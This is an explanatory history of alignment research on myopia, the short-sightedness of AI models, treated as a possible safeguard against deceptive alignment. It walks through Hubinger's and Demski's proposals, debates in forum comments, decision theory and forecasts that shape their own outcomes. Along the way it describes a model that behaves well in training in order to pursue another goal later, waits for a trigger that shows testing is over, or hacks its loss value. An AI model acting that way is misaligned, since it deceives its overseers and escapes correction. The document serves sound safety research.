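# Myopia in AI alignment: the attempt to define and verify short-sighted cognition, 2019 to 2026

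## What myopia means and why it looked like a safety property

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. In this field, a system is called myopic if it chooses the best response to its current task without considering what happens afterwards. A myopic chess program would capture a queen even if that allowed checkmate on the next move. Myopia would be a defect in most engineering, but between 2019 and 2021 a small group of alignment researchers came to see it as a possible safeguard. They reasoned that a system that gives no weight to the future has no reason to behave well now so that it can misbehave later. If someone could look inside a trained model and confirm that its reasoning was short-sighted, that might be enough to rule out this failure, one of the more worrying ways training can go wrong.

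### Training, reward and utility

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent, the usual way of setting them, measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error, moves every parameter slightly that way, and repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions and a numerical reward replaces the error, and each update makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. This training is usually divided into episodes, which are self-contained runs of a task, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, after which the learner starts afresh.

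Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour by hand, or its goal if it has one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by some internal objective, which may differ from the objective in the training code. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, though some humans choose not to have children.

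Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, summarised the point in the title of a 2019 essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*. Reward is the signal used to train the model, while utility is whatever the model itself tries to maximise, if anything. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit door is red in every training maze. In new mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects, it might still head for the door, or it might blunder into walls. The interesting case is an agent that navigates skilfully to the red objects and ignores the exit, because its skills have carried over but serve a goal its trainers never had in mind. Mikulik pointed out that the network has no access to the reward signal while it decides, since reward only shapes the updates between decisions.

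A model could end up with reward itself as its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay, defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose, for example, getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward. Whether training tends to produce such agents is a separate question.

### Deceptive alignment

The gap between reward and utility becomes more dangerous once a model understands that it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The trainers want it to go to corner A, but the robot has somehow acquired the goal of reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible, present and future. There are five episodes, and training can alter the robot only after each of the first two. The robot knows all this.

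If the model heads for B at the start, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, the trainers see nothing to fix, and it can go to B in the remaining three. This is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's goal must extend past individual training updates, the model must have some idea of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The second condition is hard to block because a capable system that works with real-world information can probably infer its own situation. The third is too, because it depends only on the model's expectations, and any sensible reasoner would leave some probability that training will end. The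 first looks easier to block because it concerns only how far ahead the model's goal reaches.

### The argument from short-sightedness

The case for myopia as a safety property goes like this:

1. A deceptive model pays a price now. The robot gives up corner B in two episodes for the sake of the last three.
2. A model that gives no weight to anything after the present episode never accepts such a price, because what the price buys counts for nothing.
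3. A short-sighted model therefore has no motive to deceive. A robot that wants B only in the current episode walks to B in the first one, in full view, and training corrects it.
4. So a check for short-sightedness could stand in for a check for deception.

The fourth step gave the argument its practical appeal. A deceptive model passes behavioural tests as a strategy, and it may wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that testers cannot fake. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor yet. A model that came across them could conclude that it was no longer in training. Behavioural tests therefore cannot rule out deception, and somebody has to inspect the model's reasoning. But deceptive reasoning could serve almost any goal, so it is hard to say in advance what it looks like. Myopia seemed easier to specify, because the inspector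 would only need to check whether anything beyond the present task affects how the model compares its options.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) took a 2019 proposal to inspect models for myopia and built it into designs for whole training schemes. In these schemes, a human overseer who can consult the model being trained examines it throughout training, and the result feeds into the updates. Gradient descent would then push the model away from deception before any had arisen, which is better than trying to catch a deceptive model afterward. Hubinger thought myopia suited this purpose because it was "simple enough to reliably enforce". He also warned that a model trained to pass an inspection may pass it without being myopic.

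The argument covers only deliberate concealment. The agent that seeks red objects would do well in every training maze however short its horizon, because in those mazes its goal and the trainers' goal lead to the same door. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post, gives a starker example. A model myopically tries to imitate a human, sees the human buying paperclips, infers that humans tend to acquire paperclips, and starts converting the universe into them.

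### Putting numbers on impatience

The standard way to express how much an agent values the future is a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Reward one period from now counts γ times as much as reward today, reward two periods away counts γ² times as much, and so on. A stream of rewards is then worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward, r₀, counts.

*Open Problems with Myopia* has a small example that later served as a test of decision theories. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. Leaving it alone gives nothing either way. For an agent whose utility is its discounted reward, pressing is worth 1 − 10γ:

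| Discount factor | Value of pressing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | presses |
| 0.05 | +0.5 | presses |
| 0.1 | 0 | is indifferent |
| 0.9 | −8 | refrains |

Refraining, like deception, means making a sacrifice now for something better later, so the researchers wanted an agent that presses. But an agent that presses in every episode scores −9 per episode from the second one onwards, which a patient agent avoids.

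A small discount factor is not enough. At 0.05 the agent presses because the penalty is only ten times the gain. If the penalty were 30, pressing would be worth −0.5 and the same agent would refrain. An agent will make a sacrifice for a reward one episode away that is R times as large if its discount factor exceeds 1/R. In the grid example the reward is modest. Walking straight to B is worth 1 and waiting is worth γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, so deception is the better choice only if γ is above roughly 0.68. A model that expected years of freedom after training would stand to gain much more from deception. Only a discount factor of exactly zero prevents the sacrifice however large the reward, and the post's definition of time-limited myopia sets the factor to zero.

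### Where the present ends

A discount factor of zero means little until someone defines the periods, and researchers have used "myopic" for at least three different cut-offs.

The shortest horizon is a single step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) treat a step as ending whenever the environment returns a reward or a response that the agent could act on. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the present reward plus the discounted sum of all later ones, while a per-step myopic learner maximises only the present reward. *AI safety via market making*, a proposal in which one model's task is to shift another's estimate by supplying information, depends on per-step myopia. A far-sighted model might release what it knows in tiny pieces to collect a reward for each, whereas a per-step myopic one should reveal everything relevant at once.

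An agent with per-episode myopia can plan up to the end of the episode but gives no weight to anything after it, so the protection this offers depends on the episode's length. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a case in which no AI takeover could succeed for at least six months. A model that wants reward only within a shorter episode has no reason to help with a takeover, and it might even earn reward by reporting other AIs that were planning one. The protection also depends on training not responding to effects beyond the episode. Carlsmith separates the "intuitive" episode, the unit that trainers choose to call an episode, from the "incentivized" episode, the span over which training punishes a model for ignoring consequences. If the effects of one conversation carry over into the next and the updates respond to them, the incentivized episode is longer than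 the intuitive one.

Per-output myopia is stricter. The model considers only how good its output is as an answer and ignores the output's effects, so the restriction is not really about time. Suppose a model must predict what a person will write after consulting it. Hubinger noted in 2020 that if the model cared about its later scores, it might give simpler, less useful answers because they would make the person easier to predict. Per-step myopia removes that incentive but leaves others. A model that seeks an overseer's immediate approval still has an incentive to tamper with the overseer's brain chemistry if the tampering works before the step ends. A model with per-output myopia would not count approval gained that way.

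### Myopic training and myopic cognition

Each of these cut-offs can describe a training procedure or a model's reasoning. Myopic training rewards each action only for its own step or episode. Myopic cognition is reasoning that picks the best answer to the present task without weighing later consequences. Myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. In an example from Carlsmith, trainers reward a model for collecting as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, and no update responds to anything that happens afterwards. The model could still learn the non-myopic goal "maximise gold coins over all time", because that goal may do about as well in training as the intended one, and gradient descent does not always eliminate goals that do slightly worse.

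The 2023 post *Non-myopia stories* describes several ways this could happen. A model could pick up far-sightedness by simulating humans, for example, or the training process could have a built-in bias towards long-term goals. Milder forms are already familiar. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training on next-word prediction produces language models that write coherent paragraphs.

Even very simple learners can depart from what their training appears to reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with the discount factor set to zero. Defecting always gave half a point more immediately, while cooperating raised the next round's reward by one point, so a learner that considered only immediate reward should defect. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm that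 keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, three runs out of five settled at around 80 to 90% cooperation. This required no foresight. The learner usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which earned −½. As a result, it rated cooperation about as highly as defection. The experiment shows that setting the discount factor to zero is a weak guarantee even of short-sighted behaviour, but it is not evidence about cognition, because an algorithm this small has no inner goals to speak of.

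Hopes for myopia as a safety property from 2019 to 2021 therefore depended on myopic cognition, which researchers had not defined. *Open Problems with Myopia* says it is "currently unclear precisely what myopic cognition is".

### Causal diagrams and decision theories

Attempts at a definition often start from a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, chance nodes are facts about the world that the agent does not set directly, and utility nodes are the quantities it tries to maximize. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows that fact when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one node affects another. An agent has a reason to influence a chance node only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that node to a utility node. For deception, the path runs from present behaviour to the next training update, then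 to later behaviour and later utility. Without the later utility node, the agent no longer has this reason to influence the update.

Such a diagram leaves open how an agent should reason when its choice is correlated with something it cannot cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor presents a transparent box and an opaque box, and you can take either the opaque box alone or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The predictor fills the boxes before you choose.

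Under causal decision theory, you choose the act with the best causal effects. Your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more whatever it contains, so you take both. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had chosen it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, you can expect $990,000 if you take only the opaque box and $11,000 if you take both, so you take only the opaque box.

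Updateless and functional decision theory also take one box, for different reasons. Updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything about its situation. Functional decision theory treats the choice as the output of a computation that the predictor has also modelled, so choosing the output also determines the prediction. Both theories disagree with evidential decision theory if the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice no longer gives it any evidence about whether the million is there. Updateless and functional reasoners would still take only the large box, so the predictor fills it for them.

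The researchers behind the button example wanted an agent that always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent open to the reasoning for taking only one box might also think its choice bears on what its counterparts in other episodes do. Later episodes would then affect its decision even with a discount factor of zero.

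## 2019: myopia as something to inspect for, and Demski's partial agency

Checking a model for short-sightedness requires some account of what short-sightedness looks like inside it. Evan Hubinger offered an early one in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (August 2019). A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Hubinger wanted a property that training could find fairly easily, that an overseer could confirm with help from AI systems, and that would guarantee the safety of any model that had it and also earned a high average reward.

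He wanted the property to be mechanistic, meaning that it describes how a model computes its answers, so that an overseer could confirm it by inspecting the model alone. A behavioural property such as "never gives dangerous advice" describes only the answers, and an overseer would have to try every possible input to confirm it.

### Preferences or a missing path

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already suggested a candidate, a model that respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to change the model. He expected it to become more corrigible over time, because the people it served would want that. Hubinger liked the idea but did not see how an overseer would verify it. The model would need an internal pointer to what people want, and if that pointer were slightly off, the model would pursue the wrong thing. He thought that aiming the pointer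 only at short-term preferences would ease the problem, but he told a commenter that he was not yet happy with any existing definition.

His other candidate was indifference, which he pictured more concretely. Suppose a model plans by running possible actions through a world model, its internal representation of how things work. A planner that expects its operators to switch it off tomorrow will normally look for actions that make this less likely. An indifferent planner may also predict the switch-off, but its search doesn't score any plan higher for preventing it. Hubinger called this a stop-gradient, an analogy he credited to the researcher Scott Garrabrant. In neural network training, a stop-gradient is an instruction that blocks learning through one path of influence and leaves the others open. Hubinger expected that an overseer could verify one without judging whether the model had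 understood anybody's preferences, because it is a fact about the structure of the search.

Myopia is the case where the stop-gradient blocks everything outside the current question. Hubinger thought a model that passed a myopia check would have no motive for deceptive alignment, though this alone would not make it safe. He proposed combining the check with a training task he trusted, imitating a human who can consult the model, and with adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on those. Adversarial training would catch ordinary mistaken goals, and the myopia check would guard against models that behave well in order to deceive their trainers.

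Training also has to be able to find such models. Hubinger argued that agents that ignore part of their own influence may be common. An agent with preferences about the world wants its world model to match the world, and it fixes a mismatch only by correcting the model, not by changing the world to fit it. This is already a kind of stop-gradient.

Hubinger was more worried about what he called "forwarding the guarantee". A model that searches over plans may choose one that contains another search, for example by writing a program that does its own planning, and nothing ensures that the new planner has the same stop-gradient. He thought that overseers might verify that the model imposes the restriction on every policy it produces. They would then have to verify a second property, which concerns systems that do not exist yet.

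### Doubts in the comments

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, doubted Christiano's candidate. Dai asked for a definition of short-term preferences, a verifiable way for a model to learn only those, and a reason to think that satisfying them would be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. Dai argued that people may not recognise a resource as valuable, and so have no short-term preference for more of it. They may also lose control without noticing, because an argument from their own AI has changed their minds. And an AI that relies on a human's understanding of what serves long-term goals would have to compete with AIs that rely on a superhuman understanding.

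Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, thought that myopia had "the wrong shape". He argued that deception arises because power gained now is useful later, so he would rather verify that a model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. David Krueger replied that somebody would have to decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to the objective, which might be difficult.

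Hubinger answered that the disadvantage of myopia depends on the task. He agreed that it would be large for a system that has to learn human values. But he thought myopia would help a model that imitates a human who consults it, because a far-sighted imitator might hand over a blank page to make the human easier to predict. A myopic imitator would match the human as closely as possible. Training would then approximate HCH, an idealised human who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. He added that without a verified guarantee, a competitive model "might be deceptively myopic".

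Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agents, objected to relying on a short horizon. A system with a horizon of one second, he wrote, would consume all the world's resources in the first half-second if that served its goal in the next. A short horizon protects people only if the system can't do anything terrible within it, and nobody knows how short that has to be. Demski also distrusted altering a system's goals to remove its motive for making trouble. He compared this to keeping an AI in a box, since both require designers to anticipate how something smarter than they are will approach an obstacle. He suspected that good solutions would correspond to accurate beliefs about the situation, but conceded that the evidence so far had not supported this.

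### Optimising through one channel and ignoring another

Despite these doubts, Demski thought Hubinger had found something general. By the end of September he had written it up in *Partial Agency* (2019), with the warning "very rough intuitions". Hubinger's myopia, Garrabrant's stop-gradients and what Demski had been calling directionality all seemed to involve an agent that can influence what it cares about through several channels but optimises through only some of them. Demski called this partial agency, as opposed to full agency, in which an agent would use every channel it has.

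His clearest case comes from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Demski wrote the condition for one player as

a* = argmaxₐ f(a, a*)

Here a* is the player's actual strategy, a ranges over the alternatives, and f is the payoff. The first argument of f covers the direct effects of the player's moves. The second covers the effects of other players knowing the strategy and responding to it. The player compares alternatives by varying the first argument and holding the second fixed, although the same strategy belongs in both places. A player who varied both together would maximise f(a, a).

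Demski mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1, both get 0 if both swerve, and both get −10 if they crash. In one equilibrium, each goes straight a tenth of the time. Going straight and swerving then both average −0.1, so neither driver gains by going straight more often if the other's strategy stays the same. But if one driver goes straight a fifth of the time and the other learns of it, the other does best by always swerving, and the first averages +0.2. A driver who holds the second argument (the other's strategy) fixed ignores this gain.

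A training procedure that rewards each round separately has the same gap. It favours whatever wins the current round, even if that lowers winnings in later rounds, which is why the term "myopia" is used.

The idea of directionality came from thinking about truth. When beliefs and reality disagree, we are supposed to change the beliefs. A measure of accuracy such as log-loss, which penalises a predictor more heavily the less probability it gave to what happened, does not include that rule, so a predictor could also lower its loss by making the world easier to predict. When the world differs from what an agent wants, however, the agent is supposed to change the world and not its wants. An agent that rewrites its own goals or reward so that it is easily satisfied has made the opposite mistake, which the field calls wireheading.

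### Who gets the credit

*Partial Agency* explains how ordinary training can enforce the right direction. In supervised learning, a network answers questions and gradient descent adjusts it after each answer according to the loss. Suppose that the network's answer to one question can somehow make the next question's correct answer easier to predict. A pattern inside the network, meaning a group of parameters that work together, gives a slightly worse first answer for this effect. With some illustrative numbers:

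| | Loss on question 1 | Loss on question 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without manipulation | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| With manipulation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Manipulation raises the loss on question 1 by 0.1 and lowers the loss on question 2 by 1.0, a net reduction of 0.9, but gradient descent never compares the totals. After question 1, it calculates how each parameter affected the loss on that question and weakens the manipulative pattern, which raised it. The update after question 2 strengthens the patterns that gave the easy answer, but not the manipulative pattern that made the answer easy.

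Demski expressed this with another two-argument function, a loss l(w, w*), where w is the network's weights. The weights affect the loss through the quality of the current answer, which is the legitimate channel, and through the effect of one answer on later questions. Training optimises only through the first channel, as a Nash player does.

The exception is that the same parameters might happen both to manipulate question 1 and to give the easy answer to question 2. Demski thought this would be fragile because other patterns can also give the easy answer and share the credit. If ten patterns split the gain of 1.0 equally, the manipulator's share is 0.1, which just offsets its penalty of 0.1 on question 1. With twenty, it has a net loss of 0.05 on every pair of questions. Patterns that answer question 1 honestly get the same share without the penalty, and Demski compared them to parasites.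 Still, the exception can happen, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Krueger and colleagues, where the move that improved the next round usually also got the credit for it.

Reinforcement learning normally connects an action with later reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would value the manipulation at 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.8 and reinforce it. Demski thought it was good that the supervised learner ignores this connection, even though it loses some accuracy, because we want a predictor to learn from the data without influencing it.

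The argument is weaker if a single coherent planner produces the answers. A mesa-optimizer that understood how its first answer changes the second question would both give up the 0.1 and gain the 1.0. Few other patterns would contain the knowledge needed to share in the gain, so the updates would keep strengthening the planner. Demski acknowledged this and said that his argument was not a direct argument against inner optimizers. He also noted that an inner optimizer need not be far-sighted. It might give short-sighted answers throughout training while holding longer-range goals, or it might have short-sighted goals that differ from the trainers'. Deceptive alignment is about networks that contain a planner, so the credit argument is least reassuring about the networks that cause the most concern.

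### Why partial optimisers exist at all

Demski found partial agency puzzling because an agent that uses all its influence should do better than one that ignores some of it. For instance, a patient trader can exploit a very impatient one. He had tended to assume that agents move towards full agency in the long run and that attempts to engineer anything less would fail.

Demski also saw two camps in the field. One is trying to remove barriers to full agency, so that agents take one box in Newcomb's problem or cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, while the other is trying to add barriers, so that an AI respects its off switch. On this view, causal decision theory is more partial than evidential decision theory because it leaves out correlations that evidential decision theory treats as influence.

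Yet partial agency seemed to be everywhere. Evolution, for example, favours a gene that reduces rivals' reproduction as much as one that increases its carriers' own, even if the species shrinks as a result.

Demski tentatively argued that learning produces partial agents by default. A learner needs to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback on each attempt. The feedback strengthens behaviour that did well on that attempt and gives no credit for effects on other attempts. Reinforcement learning without clear episodes has similar but softer boundaries. Its theory tends to assume that the learner eventually returns to the same states, and discounting makes distant reward too small to matter. On this view, a designer who wants a partial optimiser need not start with a full one and add carefully balanced penalties. He knew of no training set-up that rewards full agency, though he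 did not rule one out.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a simpler explanation, that learning algorithms treat their examples as independent draws from one source and so cannot represent one example affecting another. Demski argued in reply that Solomonoff induction does not assume independence, yet still does not learn to manipulate. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more initial weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. A free-riding hypothesis can make the same predictions as a manipulative one on question 2 and honest predictions on question 1. If the manipulator's extra loss of 0.1 is log-loss in natural units, the free-rider's weight grows relative to the manipulator's by a factor of about 1.105 with each pair of questions. If the free-rider starts with a hundredth of the manipulator's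 weight, it equals it after about 46 pairs. Eventually the manipulator has too little weight to sway the predictions.

Hubinger welcomed the post but doubted that soft boundaries rule out full agents. A full agent can look myopic in training because its own goal discounts the future, or because it is deceiving its trainers. He also suspected that full agency might be the simpler algorithm, in which case a training process that favours simplicity would favour it. Demski agreed about simplicity. He said his argument concerned the limit of long training, where manipulators eventually lose, and accepted that they might still appear in practice. This is a large concession, because no real training run reaches that limit.

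Shah was more pessimistic. He expected that the kinds of partial agency training can reward would either handicap powerful systems or fail, because a system able to reason could work out that full agency served its goal better. Demski claimed only that training can encourage partial agency as long as the rules of the game stay intact.

### A model that wants the loss to be low

Wei Dai found a different gap in *Partial Agency*. Gradient descent may give a model no incentive to tamper with future questions, but the model could still tamper with the present one. Suppose training produces a mesa-optimizer whose objective is to minimize the number stored at the place in the computer's memory that holds the loss. It would answer a very wide range of questions well, because good answers keep the number low. With a good enough world model, it might instead output a string that triggers a bug in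 the software that handles its answers, take over the machine and overwrite the number. This model is myopic in the ordinary sense, because it considers only its current answer, but it still changes the world to get a better score.

Hubinger said he would be very surprised if a mesa-optimizer did this. He expected training to find goals that are simple, fast and easy to state in terms of the model's inputs. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, which they can sense directly, rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which takes a complicated theory of the world to state. In his view, caring about a number in memory is like caring about DNA. He was therefore not very worried about models tampering with their reward, except for deceptive models, which might do it for other reasons.

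Dai was not persuaded, arguing that on sufficiently varied training data a simple stand-in would score worse than the stored loss itself, so enough training should eventually favour the stored loss. But Dai thought a deceptively aligned model might well appear first. Another commenter described how a model could develop the problem after training. It starts out with accurate answers as its goal, later learns that a memory location always holds the same value as "accurate answer", and gradually shifts its goal to the memory location.

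Neither side had experimental evidence. Both could be right, because Hubinger's analogy is mostly about which goals training finds first, while Dai's reply is about where training ends up. Demski leaned towards Hubinger's intuition but accepted that Dai had separated two ideas that his own post had treated as one. Myopia is the weaker condition, and a myopic model can still push the world towards its predictions.

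### Defining myopia

Demski tried to define the concept in *Defining Myopia* (October 2019), the fourth post of his *Partial Agency* sequence. He began by noting that he had confused being episodic with being myopic. A system that predicts the next item in a long sequence may use everything it has seen so far, and its experience need not come in episodes. It is still myopic if it aims only to get the next item right.

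He then proposed what he called a generalized objective. An agent's decisions and rewards are numbered in order, and fₙ(i) is the weight on reward i in decision n. An ordinary agent uses the same weights for every decision. Demski suggested calling an objective myopic if no single set of weights applies to all decisions, so that different decisions serve different goals.

| Objective | How much decision n values reward i | Myopic on this definition? |
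|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Episodic myopia | 1 if i falls in the same episode as n, otherwise 0 | yes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | falls with delay, quickly at first and then slowly | yes |
| Exponential discounting | cⁱ, with c below 1 | no |

Hyperbolic discounting is myopic under this definition. Suppose an agent weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay in days) and can have either 10 units on day 10 or 15 on day 11. On day 0 the options are worth about 0.91 and 1.25, so the agent plans to wait. On day 10 they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10. The day-0 agent would have committed itself to waiting if it could. An exponential discounter never has this conflict because the ratio between the two options' values stays the same as time passes. Even a discount factor of 0.05 therefore counts as non-myopic, although it produces an agent that presses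 in the button example, because the definition concerns whether an agent's decisions agree with each other, not how impatient it is.

Demski acknowledged that an absolutely myopic predictor can still choose among self-fulfilling prophecies, since the gain comes on the same question as the choice. He also noted that myopia requires decisions to be made without bargaining between them, because bargaining leads to decisions based on shared weights, and the myopia disappears. This requirement rules out any decision theory that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma.

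Even an exponential discounter can have preferences that are inconsistent over time. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem many times, with gaps so long that reputation hardly matters and a predictor that knows about as much about the agent as the agent does. It prefers to take both boxes each time, but it would rather be an agent that takes one box on future occasions, and would commit to that if it could.

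A second definition in the post is broader and covers these cases. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma miss one, since both would do better if both cooperated. Demski suggested treating an agent's separate decisions like the players and calling the agent myopic if it refuses certain Pareto improvements among them. He found this unsatisfying because it specifies only what a myopic agent fails to do, and an inspector needs something to look for.

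One reader complained that the post had left him more confused about the word. Demski replied months later that any definition, including his own, was too hasty, and that he had been using "myopia" to keep attention on a group of related examples. In a later essay, *Myopia Mythology*, he still called it a cluster of things that people were trying to turn into a research programme. He ranked agents from extremely far-sighted to extremely short-sighted and put the dangerous ones in the middle, including agents that would burn the planet for a short-term gain. He expected systems to be indifferent to the future, and therefore not to resist modification, only at the extremely short-sighted end. A commenter asked for more rigorous arguments and pointed out that strict rule-followers have drawbacks too.

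### The conjecture about full agency

*Defining Myopia* closes with a conjecture that no learning system can produce full agency, meaning that none eventually learns to take every Pareto improvement. Demski admitted that the conjecture was vague and gave a reason to doubt it. Agents often benefit from making themselves more consistent, so there may be a pull towards full agency that a training procedure could use.

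Ofer, a regular commenter, offered a counterexample from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of models, copy the ones that score well and discard the rest. The example involved a parameter that, when large, leads a model to make predictions in round 1 that make the examples in round 2 easier. The credit argument shows that gradient descent would not push this parameter up, but Ofer reasoned that in a population, models with a large value would do better in round 2 and be copied more often. Demski asked why those models in particular would do better, since every model in the population gets the easier examples and benefits equally, including those that did nothing to bring them about. Ofer agreed and marked the argument as incorrect on 9 November 2019, leaving the conjecture open.

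Demski gave it some support in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). A predictor is shown the right answer, which indicates how it should adjust, but an agent learning to act never observes what a different action would have earned. Its reward may also come late, with the critical action at time 12 and the payoff at time 32. Some methods avoid these problems by dividing experience into episodes or by assuming that the same situations recur. Otherwise, the agent needs a model of which actions lead to which rewards, which it has to learn by prediction.

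That splits the agent into two parts, one that tries to be accurate and one that tries to get what it wants. If the second interferes with the first, the feedback becomes worthless. If learning to act always requires a model, and models always involve some myopia, then the conjecture is true. Demski called this reasoning "pretty out there" and did not assign it a high probability.

### Goals over outputs

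Hubinger's main response to *Defining Myopia* was that even absolute myopia would not be enough to prevent deception. He distinguished between goals about the state of the world, goals about the agent's own experience, and goals about its output. He thought a goal about the world too easily leads to full agency, and an agent that cares about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. He wanted per-output myopia, in which the goal concerns only the output. Another commenter added that "output" has to mean the output as the program's code formally defines it, because if it means the physical state of some memory cells, the goal is about the world again.

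Demski saw a problem with this. Any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output at the expected value of its consequences under the old goal. For example, a model that maximises paperclips might expect answer A to lead to 10 paperclips and answer B to lead to 3. The new goal gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 3. It mentions only outputs, but a model that has it still picks A whenever the paperclip maximiser would.

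Demski supposed that Hubinger meant to allow only sufficiently simple output goals. Hubinger did not think simplicity was the right test and instead wanted "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences of said output". This moves the requirement from the goal to the way the model computes it. The paperclip scores of 10 and 3 fail because the model got them by predicting what would happen after each answer. A model could also score an answer by how closely it matches what a human would write, and that score passes as long as the model does not compute it by predicting the answer's effects.

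An overseer therefore has to trace how the model arrives at each score and rule out that any part of the calculation depends on consequences. Finding that the model's goal mentions only outputs is not enough. The absence of such dependence is still a mechanistic property, as Hubinger had wanted, but it is harder to check than a missing path in a simple world model. Lonely causal decision theory, in 2021, was an attempt to specify exactly which consequences the calculation has to leave out.

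## 2019 to 2023: systems whose outputs change what they are scored on

A myopic predictor, which gains nothing by making later questions easier, may still gain by influencing the outcome it is currently predicting. For example, a forecast of a bank run can start one, and the forecaster is then scored on an outcome that its forecast helped cause. This can happen even with a discount factor of zero.

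Demski wrote a short story about this, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), as part of his *Partial Agency* sequence. A company is building a general-purpose predictor and training it only for accuracy. One engineer sees no risk of manipulation, because they think an answer isn't really separate from the observation it predicts. Asking how the observation depends on the answer is then like asking how likely an event is given that same event, and that probability is always one.

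The argument fails once somebody reads the answer. People act on a published forecast, so an accurate forecast has to account for its own effects. A forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate in the world that results from announcing it. "The sun will rise tomorrow" is a harmless fixed point. People usually reserve the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases with at least two fixed points, where the forecast helps determine which comes true.

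### A forecast that moves its own target

A forecast of a petrol shortage can make the shortage more likely, because drivers who expect one fill their tanks. Suppose that if the published probability is p, the actual probability is 0.1 + 0.4p.

The forecaster's loss is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the shortage happens and p² if it does not. If q is the actual probability, the expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². When the forecast cannot affect q, this is lowest at p = q, so the forecaster does best by publishing what it believes. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the honest report is always the single best one.

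Here the forecast does affect q. Putting 0.1 + 0.4p in place of q turns the expected loss into 0.1 + 0.2p + 0.2p².

| Published forecast | Probability of a shortage after publication | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.122 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.139 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.178 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.250 |

The only fixed point is 1/6. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence publishes 0 instead, because that gives the lowest loss, even though the probability of a shortage is then 0.1. Here the false report happens to make shortages rarer. In the mirror-image case, where the probability is 0.5 + 0.4p, the fixed point is 5/6. The same forecaster would publish 1 and raise the probability of a shortage to 0.9, because expected squared error is lower when the outcome is easier to predict, whether or not anybody wants that outcome.

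*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022), by Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Caspar Oesterheld, shows that the example is typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. If the relation between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth family, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fixed point.

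For squared error, the best report (unless it is 0 or 1) satisfies a simple equation. If f(p) is the probability of the event after the forecaster publishes p, and f′(p) is how steeply that probability responds, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

The left side is the amount by which the forecaster misreports, and it equals the strength of the forecaster's influence times the report's distance from one half. With weak influence, such as f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p, the fixed point is 1/3, but the best report is 0.3125, which makes the event's actual probability about 0.331. In the petrol example, the equation gives a report of −0.5, so the forecaster reports 0, the lowest possible probability.

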